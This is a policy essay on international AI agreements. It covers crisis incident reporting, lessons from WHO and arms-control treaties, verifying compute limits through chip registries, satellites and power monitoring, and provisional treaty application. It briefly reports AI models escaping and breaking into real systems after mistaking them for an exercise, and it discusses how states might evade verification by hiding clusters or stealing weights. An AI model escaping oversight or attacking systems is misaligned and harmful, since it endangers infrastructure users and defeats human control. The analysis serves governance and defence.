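Regular contributions to the fund on a fixed scale would work better than appeals during an emergency, because a government couldn't delay paying to see whether others will pay. Rich countries with AI industries could reasonably pay more. The fund should be able to spend some money before anyone has decided who was at fault.

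### Raising a false alarm

A duty to pause after an accident gives a country that is behind in AI development a reason to report accidents in its rival's laboratories. It could claim to have traced an attack to a rival's model and gain several weeks on that rival while investigators examined the evidence. Everyone may suffer later if such claims lead governments to take the next warning less seriously.

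Even an alarm raised in good faith can do some of this damage. WHO first declared an international emergency under the 2005 regulations in April 2009, over swine flu. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization’s International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that critics accused WHO of causing unnecessary fear and that several member states did not follow its recommendations.

The treaty banning chemical weapons has two safeguards against abuse that could be useful in an AI agreement. A state may demand an inspection of another state's territory at short notice, but three quarters of the treaty's council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if they find the demand frivolous or abusive. The council can also consider making a state that abused the procedure pay towards the cost. An AI agreement could require an accuser to give its technical evidence to a joint panel, and could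 end any pause after a few days unless the panel found the evidence credible. States should not have to pay for honest mistakes, or they would wait until they were certain before warning anyone.

### What governments changed after the pandemic

In May 2021, the Independent Panel urged states to adopt a new pandemic convention within six months, while their determination was highest, but they took four years. Meanwhile, they amended the health regulations, which was easier because the text and its institutions already existed.

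States proposed or endorsed more than 300 amendments to the International Health Regulations and adopted a small fraction of them (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025, *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*). WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one. Each state must name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. WHO must help countries get medical products, and states must support this, but only as far as their laws and resources allow.

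The amendments do little about opportunism. They set up a committee to review how states carry out the regulations, but Habibi and colleagues point out that it is meant to help states learn from one another and has no role in holding them to account. They also create a financial mechanism to find funding, but not the fund that developing countries wanted. According to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, the amendments entered into force for most member states on 19 September 2025 and give WHO no new powers. The United States had started the push for amendments but rejected them in July 2025, as reported in a Reuters story summarised in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025).

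The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025, goes further to prevent hoarding. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating drug makers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, medicines and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

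But states have not agreed on the annex that would make this exchange work, and they can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, as PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that in September negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen. Two weeks of talks in November ended with a renewed commitment to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, so it will enter into force more than seven years after the pandemic began, if it does at all.

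The dispute is about whether countries that share information can count on getting anything back. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's delegate, who spoke for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region: "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back." African states want sharing and benefits to have equal weight. Under their proposal, pathogen samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that supply them, and manufacturers would get access only after signing contracts.

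These governments have some reason for suspicion. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007 because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. States responded in 2011 with a separate framework for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers that benefit from shared samples contribute money and products. Indonesia's refusal was in one sense opportunistic, since it put other countries at risk, but it also won a fairer arrangement. Countries without AI companies could bargain similarly over evidence from attacks on their networks. If American and Chinese companies want that evidence, an agreement should promise the countries that supply it quick access to the resulting fixes.

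### What companies know and governments don't

In most AI incidents, the developer would know before its government did. A company that discloses an incident may lose customers, face lawsuits and attract regulators, but if it stays silent, most of the damage falls on other people. Its choice therefore resembles the government's choice in the illustration, except that the company has even less reason to consider the harm to other countries. Competitors can also exploit the incident by advertising their own safety or releasing a product early while the company is busy with repairs.

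The disclosures of 2026 show that companies sometimes behave better than this. Anthropic could probably have kept its models' break-ins secret, but it published an account of them. OpenAI also came forward, though only after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. The harm was limited in both cases, however, and a company would have much more to lose by admitting that it had caused deaths.

Each government would have to impose the duty to report through its own law. Penalties are more practical here because governments can fine companies far more easily than they can penalise one another. Governments can combine penalties with some protection for prompt reports. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA scheme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and their reports help other pilots avoid the same mistake. Ten days would be too long to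 wait for a report of an escaped AI system, but offering leniency for candid reports could work with a shorter deadline.

Developing countries in the pandemic talks want commitments from drug companies as well as governments. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional groups that spoke at the start of a negotiating round in September 2026 called for binding contracts with these companies. A similar arrangement for AI could require companies to sign contracts to report incidents and share fixes before they could buy chips, rent large amounts of computing power or sell to governments. It would reach companies in countries outside the treaty if they needed suppliers or customers in member countries, but not a secret government project with its own chips.

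### Cooperation in the pandemic and the limits of the comparison

States and scientists also cooperated a great deal in 2020. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* records that WHO published a protocol for testing two days after the first genome became public. An international coalition was funding vaccine research by 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 confirmed cases. African governments set up a joint platform to buy supplies, and a system led by the UN and WHO eventually delivered half the essential supplies that low- and middle-income countries received, according to the Independent Panel.

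This cooperation suggests that governments are not opportunistic by nature. They and their scientists shared most readily when they had little to lose or already had networks from earlier outbreaks. Governments kept masks and vaccines for themselves when supplies were short and voters were frightened. Negotiators of an AI agreement could expect technical teams to share information about a worm fairly freely, but chips, military models and evidence of a state's own mistakes would need firmer rules.

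Opportunism is more tempting in an AI crisis than it was in the virus outbreak. Doctors in many hospitals could see patients with the new pneumonia, but the first evidence of an AI escape may exist only in one company's logs. An escaped model could also be among its owner's most valuable assets, whereas the virus gave China no strategic advantage. Reporting the escape might reveal the model's abilities to rivals and lead to demands that its owner stop using it.

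Sharing information openly is also more dangerous in an AI crisis than in a pandemic. Laboratories everywhere used the virus's genome to make tests and vaccines, but a full account of how an AI system broke into power companies could help criminals repeat the attack before everyone had installed the fix. States may therefore need to share technical details with only a small group of responders at first, which gives members of that group another opportunity to exploit the information.

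The health system's targets would also be far too slow for a crisis that spread as fast as WannaCry, which went worldwide within a day. Talwar and colleagues describe an increasingly common standard that allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to start responding.

Cooperation should be easier on AI than on pandemics in one respect, because an AI agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China. The health regulations need nearly every government to cooperate, since a new virus can appear almost anywhere. Either country would have a reason not to hide an escape or exploit the other's accident, because it may need the other's help with an accident of its own a few months later.

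## Whether violations can be detected and answered in time

An agreement to limit AI is stable only if other states can detect a violation and respond within the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to gain a decisive advantage once it stops complying. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy. Negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran wanted the country to need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, instead of two or three months, so that other governments would have time to act.

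Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare the expected value of cheating on an agreement with the value of keeping it. In their model, a working agreement is worth 1 to each of two rivals, while catastrophe and losing the race are both worth 0. Let U be the value of winning, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that whoever cheats first wins if it doesn't. Cheating then has an expected value of U × (1 − p) × w, and a state should keep the agreement as long as this is below 1.

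With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if w, the cheater's chance of winning the race, is above 74%. Fast detection keeps w close to 50%, because the other side starts racing almost as soon as the cheater does. But a government that puts U at 2 needs only a 56% chance of winning, so a modest head start would tempt it to cheat.

In this model, the other side responds to cheating by abandoning the agreement too. This response is quick and removes much of the cheater's advantage, but it restarts the dangerous race. Stopping the forbidden project through sanctions, or through the sabotage and force that MIRI's draft treaty allows, would take longer.

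### How long a breakout would take

If a country tried to cheat by building a large new data centre, other governments would probably see the site long before anyone could use it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the largest sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of power, and their cooling equipment is hard to hide.

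A state that already has a large data centre could move much faster. By a rough calculation, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would pass the ceiling in MIRI's draft, 10²⁴ operations, in seven hours and reach 10²⁶ in about a month. Passing the ceiling would bring no decisive advantage, because it is far below today's frontier, so the breakout time is probably weeks or months. Inspectors would still have to notice a violation within days, because governments would need most of that time to respond.

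A hidden cluster of 10,000 such chips would need about ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Smaller clusters would take longer to reach that total, but they may also take much longer to find.

Someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to train one. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, the weights of the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. A state that had stolen a model or secretly kept a forbidden one also couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

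No plausible inspection is fast enough to catch the theft of a model. Theft may not be decisive by itself, since the thief gains only what the victim already had and needs many chips to use the model on a large scale. But nobody can reverse a theft, so security has to prevent it.

Better training methods are even harder to detect, because a small group might find one using little computation. MIRI's drafters cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is the slowest rate Barnett gives. After about 14 months at the fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²², which the draft allows without permission. During that time, satellites and inspectors might have nothing to see.

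Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but says some are not ready and others may be undesirable. Barnett thinks other states might notice if a government recruited top researchers for a secret programme, because there are so few such researchers. Recruitment will become a less reliable sign of a secret programme as AI systems do more of the research.

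An agreement can also lengthen the breakout time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) want verification and enforcement to make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A one-month run would then take over eight years, long enough that even slow inspectors might find it. This is probably the best argument for limiting the size of unregistered clusters, even though some cheating will go undetected.

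### Finding the chips

Verification starts with a chip registry, in which the manufacturer records each AI chip as it leaves the factory and every later owner reports where it is. Inspectors visit a random sample of sites to check that the reported chips are there. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few factories make them.

Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

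A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s.

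The technology for tracking chips is close to usable, but legislation lags behind it. In November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that US senators might add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the Act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

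*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that would give the government up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept "periodic on-site audits" instead of location signals. Rehman objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, owners will move the evidence beforehand. The bill also covers only chips that leave the United States, and China would want to know about the rest.

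Satellites can find large clusters without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because these sites have cooling towers that look out of place on such small buildings. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

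These results assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Outside observers often can't tell who is using a data centre, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out.

Electricity records may reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft allows to go unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less electricity at night, so such a cluster would stand out if it had its own meter. A violator might hide it behind the meter of a larger business, and about 235,000 American sites are big enough for this, so inspectors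 would have to visit some of them at random.

| Operations in the secret training run | Hidden 16-chip clusters | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger violations are easier to catch because there are more clusters to find. The US workplace safety agency already makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so inspections on this scale are feasible. But MIRI's ceiling is only 10²⁴ FLOP, and random visits would rarely catch a run just above it. Two years is also a long time for a violation to go undetected, and at the rate in the table, inspectors would have only about a 12% chance of finding the 131-cluster run in its first month.

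British Columbia's experience offers some encouragement for detecting hidden chip clusters through their electricity use. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers there stole electricity at about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%. But this method detects only unmetered electricity, so it would miss a hidden cluster whose operators paid for all the power it used.

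Parshall also gives a formula for deterrence, in which a rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain/(gain + penalty). If a government values a secret frontier model at more than 19 times the penalty, even a 95% chance of discovery won't deter it.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Most proposals restrict the training of new AI models but allow the use of existing ones. The same chips can train and run models, so inspectors need to know how the chips are being used as well as how many there are.

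One solution is to make operators declare every job and keep records of it. Inspectors choose parts of the work at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration was probably true. The inspectors then add up the declared work and compare it with the total the chips could have done, using power meters or other sensors to look for undeclared jobs. Another method is to tap the cables between chips and check that the traffic fits the declaration.

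*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expect that states could get around the technical ones until researchers have made substantial progress.

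Research in 2026 made some progress on monitoring AI chips through their power use, which follows a regular rhythm during training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm, tested on simulated data centres. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a related check that worked when its reference data covered every declared type of job. If a type was missing from that data, the monitor either raised the alarm almost continuously or failed to detect violations. This is a serious weakness because companies keep inventing new types of job for their chips.

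*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the mechanisms best suited to treaties as mostly speculative or in need of research, and those that governments could use now as of little use for a treaty. As of late 2026, states could start registries, satellite monitoring, site visits, interviews and whistleblower programmes, but they did not yet have a reliable device for determining what a rival's chips were computing.

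Interviews and whistleblowers are simple but important ways to detect violations. Inspectors can question engineers separately and look for contradictions. A secret project needs technicians, electricians and managers, any of whom might report it. Parshall estimates that 131 hidden clusters would keep at least one or two people busy with repairs alone.

But the results are hard to predict because they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret military project could go to prison in either China or the United States. Even if an agreement required states to protect such people, a state that was cheating would have a strong reason not to protect them.

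### Rules that the chips enforce

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., June 2025) describes a way to build verification into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which could read everything that entered or left. Without revealing the model or the data, the guarantee processor could sign a statement that the AI chip had followed the rules.

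The guarantee processor could also enforce the rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a compute threshold unless the model had passed certain safety checks. Aarne and Petrie suggest that all the major powers should have to sign any change to the rules, which would prevent either the United States or China from rewriting the limits alone. They also suggest that each version of the rules should expire after perhaps three months.

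Aarne and Petrie think an agreement is probably more stable if states check compliance with its limits than if chips enforce them. If states rely on checking, each can still resume work at once, so a state that cheats gains only a short lead. If chips enforce the limits and one state secretly finds a way around them, it can race ahead while its rival's chips remain locked, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them.

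However, an agreement that relies on checking alone could collapse very suddenly, because everyone would still have unrestricted chips and could turn them to forbidden work the same day. Enforcement would also be more stable if even a brief violation could be decisive, since no response would come soon enough. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find it particularly plausible that a brief violation could be decisive, because the violator might have only hours to act. A cautious government could reserve enforcement for the few activities where a brief violation could do permanent damage.

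Each country would also suspect the other of building a back door into the hardware. One remedy is to fit each device with two processors, one from each side, and shut it down if they disagree. Another is to test finished devices at random. If inspectors tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one fake if there were a thousand. They would probably find none if there were only ten, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

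A government could also claim that some of its chips had gone missing. Aarne and Petrie propose operating licences that other states could refuse to renew, so that missing chips would eventually stop working. This would help with future chips, but it remains a proposal. The millions of ordinary chips already in use would have to be registered and inspected for years.

### AI agents that follow treaties

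States may soon use AI agents for much of what they do. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build these agents to obey their instructions except when that would violate a chosen treaty. For example, a military's agent might plan a cyber operation but refuse to attack hospitals. If other states could verify that a country's agents worked this way, they would need to watch the country itself less closely.

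Treaty-following AI agents could help in a crisis because they could refuse a forbidden order within seconds. But other states would need to know which agents a government was using. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and secretly run another. Ruling this out would require workload checks that nobody has yet made reliable, so these agents would supplement verification rather than replace it.

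The agents would also have to interpret the treaty correctly. Diplomats often leave words vague so that everyone can sign, so an agent might have to decide in the middle of a conflict what "critical infrastructure" means. *Treaty-Following AI* considers both the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and special bodies to settle such questions. It also argues that an agent's acts should legally count as acts of the state that deploys it, which would at least make clear who was responsible for a mistake.

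In the incidents of 2026, Anthropic's models attacked real systems mostly because they believed they were in an exercise. An agent that sincerely tried to follow a treaty could break it by making the same mistake. The proposal also concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later, but the models that escaped that summer belonged to companies.

### What earlier treaties caught and missed

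Without inspections, a treaty violation can go unproven for years, as happened under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built a vast secret weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but had little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention entered into force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on states' own reports.

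Inspectors also miss secret activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency was already inspecting Iran's declared nuclear sites when an exiled opposition group revealed secret ones in 2002. The agency then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. A deal limiting the programme came in 2015, 13 years after the exposure. The United States left it in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

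The record on chemical weapons is similar. Syria joined the convention against them in 2013 and used them again afterwards. It lost its vote in the organisation that enforces the treaty in April 2021, four years after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. In the convention's first 25 years, no state used its right to demand a short-notice inspection.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons worked better. Under START I, the two sides counted each other's missile silos by satellite, exchanged data, and inspected each other's bases at short notice. Foreign inspectors stayed at certain missile factories around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. A joint commission settled disputes privately.

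But this access depended on political goodwill. Inspections under the later New START treaty stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The United States declared Russia non-compliant five months later, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

Chip factories and large data centres are like missile factories in that inspectors can watch a few gates and count objects. AI research is more like biology, where a small, ordinary building can hold either harmless or forbidden work. Past arms control therefore gives much more reason to think that large-scale training can be verified than that research can.

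It also suggests that response may be a greater weakness than detection. If a state could break out in a month, other governments would not have four years to agree on sanctions. They would need to agree beforehand on what evidence would be enough to act on and what each of them would do.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and cheaper training

Companies and armed forces fear that inspectors would steal their secrets. The United States rejected one proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect confidential business information, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI makes the problem worse because an entire model fits on a pocket-sized disk.

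Engineers are trying to develop ways for inspectors to confirm a fact without seeing the data behind it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record traffic for later checking in a way both sides could trust, but the gateway is still a schematic design. Until such devices work, inspectors can count chips, read power meters and seal doors without learning much about a model. These methods address concerns about secrecy well at commercial data centres, but less well at military ones, because a government may want to conceal that the building exists.

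Verification also raises a sovereignty objection, because each country would have to admit its main rival's inspectors. Verification is meant to remove the doubt that US Vice President JD Vance expressed when asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. START is evidence that hostile governments can accept such inspections when they get the same access in return.

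Power monitoring is less suited to mutual inspection. Parshall assumes trustworthy data from a country's own grid, but a government hiding a cluster could falsify that data. Foreign inspectors could install their own sealed meters at substations, but few defence ministries would tolerate giving them a live map of the country's electricity supply. States would probably have to rely more on satellites and intelligence, which are weakest at detecting small sites.

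Location checks raise a milder version of the same worry. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia fears that tracking would make foreign customers trust it less, and the Chinese government also opposes such measures. The fear of back doors is partly misplaced, because a check that measures signal delay doesn't require a way to control the chip remotely, but a customer in Beijing can't easily confirm that the chip does nothing else.

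The spread of efficient training is the strongest objection, because the problem gets worse every year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that developers could exceed the thresholds in several laws and proposals by spreading a large training run across clusters too small to require registration. Rahman recommends limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, tracking chips better and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would make cheating slower and more expensive, but lowering the memory limit further would subject more universities and small businesses to inspection.

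Aarne and Petrie reply that better methods also help whoever has the most chips. A small secret cluster would produce better models, but frontier models would improve too, and the leading powers could use them for defence. This argument is persuasive if the fear is that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, but not if a fixed level of ability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It also fails under MIRI's draft, which would halt frontier progress while secret projects caught up.

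### Verifying a halt during a crisis

Under a standing limit, inspectors have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work, possibly for decades. A halt ordered during a fast-onset crisis might last ten days, and states would need to know within hours or days whether others were obeying it. Some of the hardest parts of verification are easier in a short halt.

Hidden clusters matter less in a short halt. In ten days, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. That would break the halt but would not bring anyone close to today's frontier. Random inspections also couldn't find small clusters in time. Inspectors would have to visit about 5,300 sites in a week to have a 95% chance of finding one of Parshall's 131 clusters. They would do better to concentrate on known large data centres.

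At those sites, inspectors could check whether the machines are on instead of what they are computing. Barnett suggests that states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. An operator could cut the power to a whole building from one point. Inspectors would read the meters, walk through the halls and seal the switches, while infrared satellites measured the site cooling. None of this requires a new kind of chip or reveals anything about a model.

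Inspectors would have to be stationed near the data centres before a crisis began, because if they needed visas and flights, the first days would pass before they saw anything. The START inspectors who lived beside missile factories are a useful model, and a few dozen people could cover the largest data centres in each country. They would need secure telephones and permission to enter immediately, and both governments would have to agree in advance on which sites the inspections covered.

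States can currently verify a complete shutdown of data centres, but it would be very expensive because the same data centres serve hospitals, banks and millions of other users. A government might reasonably refuse to order one based on an uncertain warning. It would prefer to stop only new training, or only the model that had caused the trouble, but verifying such a narrow halt would require workload checks that are still in development.

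They could narrow this gap by housing large training clusters and the computers that serve customers in separate buildings with separate power supplies. A halt could then cut power to the training buildings and leave the others running. Owners who now move chips between the two kinds of work would lose that flexibility. A cheat could try to train a model in the customer buildings, but it would have to reorganise them while inspectors watched and would probably not get far in ten days.

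Even a halt that everyone obeyed would not stop copies of a model that had already escaped, but it could keep the largest concentrations of computing power out of their reach and stop companies from making the situation worse. The two governments could test how quickly a halt would take effect by each shutting down one training site for an hour with the other's inspectors present.

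## Legal clauses for crises that move faster than negotiation

Inspectors who can confirm a halt within hours are of little use unless states have agreed who may order it, what has to stop and when it ends. Diplomats could not write those rules during a ten-day emergency, so drafters have to settle most of them beforehand. But nearly every choice that makes a treaty work faster also makes it harder to join or easier to abuse.

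### One treaty or a framework with protocols

States could put everything into one treaty, or agree on a framework convention and add protocols, which are separate treaties attached to it. A single treaty lets negotiators trade concessions across subjects. For example, China might accept inspectors in exchange for looser chip controls. But the easy duties must wait until everyone has agreed on the hard ones.

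Scholefield and colleagues cite the researchers Maas and Villalobos, who warn that a separate treaty for each AI problem could fragment the law. Maas and Villalobos prefer a framework convention. To keep it from becoming too vague, they would list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one.

Such frameworks have a mixed record. In the ozone convention of 1985, states promised little more than research, but they added binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The UN's climate convention took effect in 1994, but its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005, without the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that AI moves too fast for states to copy the ozone model unchanged, and proposes putting restrictions in place from the start and deciding later when to loosen them.

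The main treaty should probably contain the duties that states must carry out on the first day of a fast-onset crisis, such as warning other states and briefly halting dangerous work. Lasting limits on AI training could go into a protocol, so that a government that rejects them could still join the main treaty. But states might sign the easier main treaty and never join the protocol, even if there were a timetable for doing so.

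The United States could use a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses, instead of seeking the Senate's approval for a treaty. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) found that Senate-approved treaties last longer. A rival would want that durability before it gave up training runs. Durability matters less for a duty to warn, which can take effect immediately. The 1971 American-Soviet agreement on reporting nuclear accidents did so on the day the two governments signed it.

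### Who joins and when the duties start

An agreement between the United States and China would be the quickest to negotiate and would cover most frontier development. But an escaped model could attack hospitals in Brazil from rented servers in Singapore, and neither Brazil nor Singapore would have any duties under the agreement. A coalition of American allies would agree more easily, but a halt that left out China would give it time to catch up. A treaty open to every state could bind both the countries under attack and those hosting the servers, but it would take the longest to write.

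Existing AI frameworks offer limited help. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that groups of rich countries, such as the G7, have let like-minded outsiders adopt their commitments, while many regional arrangements stay closed to states elsewhere. Because the outsiders' commitments are voluntary, they spread shared principles more than binding obligations.

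Different duties can start at different times, so drafters don't need a single membership rule. The duties to warn and assist could begin once any three states have joined, as under the 1986 notification convention. The duty to halt could begin once both the United States and China have ratified, since neither would stop alone. If the treaty didn't specify when it takes effect, then under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it would not do so until every negotiating state had agreed to be bound.

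A treaty that cannot enter into force until certain named states ratify it gives each of those states a veto. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. An AI treaty that required ratification only by the United States and China could be blocked by fewer states, but both are among those that have signed the test ban without ratifying it.

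### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention offers a partial way around slow ratification by letting states agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. According to the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), this normally creates a legally binding duty, and a state that breaks it is responsible as it would be for any other breach. States can start provisional application on the day they sign. They can also agree to it through a conference resolution, or through one state's declaration that the others accept.

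Syria's case shows how quickly a treaty can be applied in a crisis. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and said it would apply the treaty at once. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally entered into force for Syria. Joining quickly did not guarantee that Syria would act in good faith, and it later used chemical weapons again. The treaty and its inspectorate had also existed for 16 years, whereas an AI treaty signed during a crisis would have no inspectors to send.

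Provisionally applying only some articles of an AI treaty before ratification may work better than applying the whole text. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 lets a state declare, when it signs, that it will provisionally apply just the two articles on when it must refuse to export weapons. An AI treaty could allow the same for its articles on warnings and short halts, and leave inspections and training limits until ratification.

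By default, a state can end its provisional application of a treaty without a notice period, by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. A government could therefore leave a halt overnight. Drafters can add a delay, as the EU and South Korea did in a trade agreement. Their clause, reproduced by the International Law Commission, ends provisional application on the first day of the month after notice is given. Thirty full days would be better for AI, because under that clause a notice sent on the 31st would take effect the next day.

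The other weakness is domestic. The UN General Assembly has stressed the "essentially voluntary and optional nature" of provisional application, and many constitutions restrict what a government may promise without its parliament. Governments also have reason to be careful because in 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had applied provisionally but never ratified. An American president could probably use existing authority to order officials to share warnings, but a company told to stop training might sue.

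### What should trigger a halt

A treaty's duties could take effect when a measurement, such as compute or a test score, crosses a threshold, when a government declares that an incident has begun, or when experts vote to activate them. Any of these triggers can stop harmless work or miss a real crisis. No treaty has yet used them for AI, so nobody knows how often these errors would occur.

The closest evidence comes from *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which applied eight escalation criteria to ten incidents. The criteria sent five incidents to international coordination and two to a lower level of alert, and discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so their results can't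 show how many false alarms the criteria would raise in ordinary use.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft but can't see the harm, which happens on other people's computers. WHO's rules avoid this problem for a few diseases, such as smallpox, by requiring states to report even a single case.

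Made-up numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose states record 100 suspicious AI incidents a year, two of which are the start of real crises. A measured threshold flags 10% of the harmless incidents and misses half of the real crises, because some dangers take a form nobody measured. Governments wrongly declare crises in 2% of the harmless incidents and miss 40% of the real crises, through ignorance or concealment. Experts flag 1% of the harmless incidents and miss 10% of the real crises, but they need three days.

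| What triggers a halt | False halts a year | Real crises missed | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | 10 | 50% | Minutes |
| Government declaration | 2 | 40% | Hours to days |
| Vote of experts | 1 | 10% | 3 days |
| Threshold or declaration, ended after 3 days unless experts confirm it | 12, nearly all short | 28% | Minutes to days |

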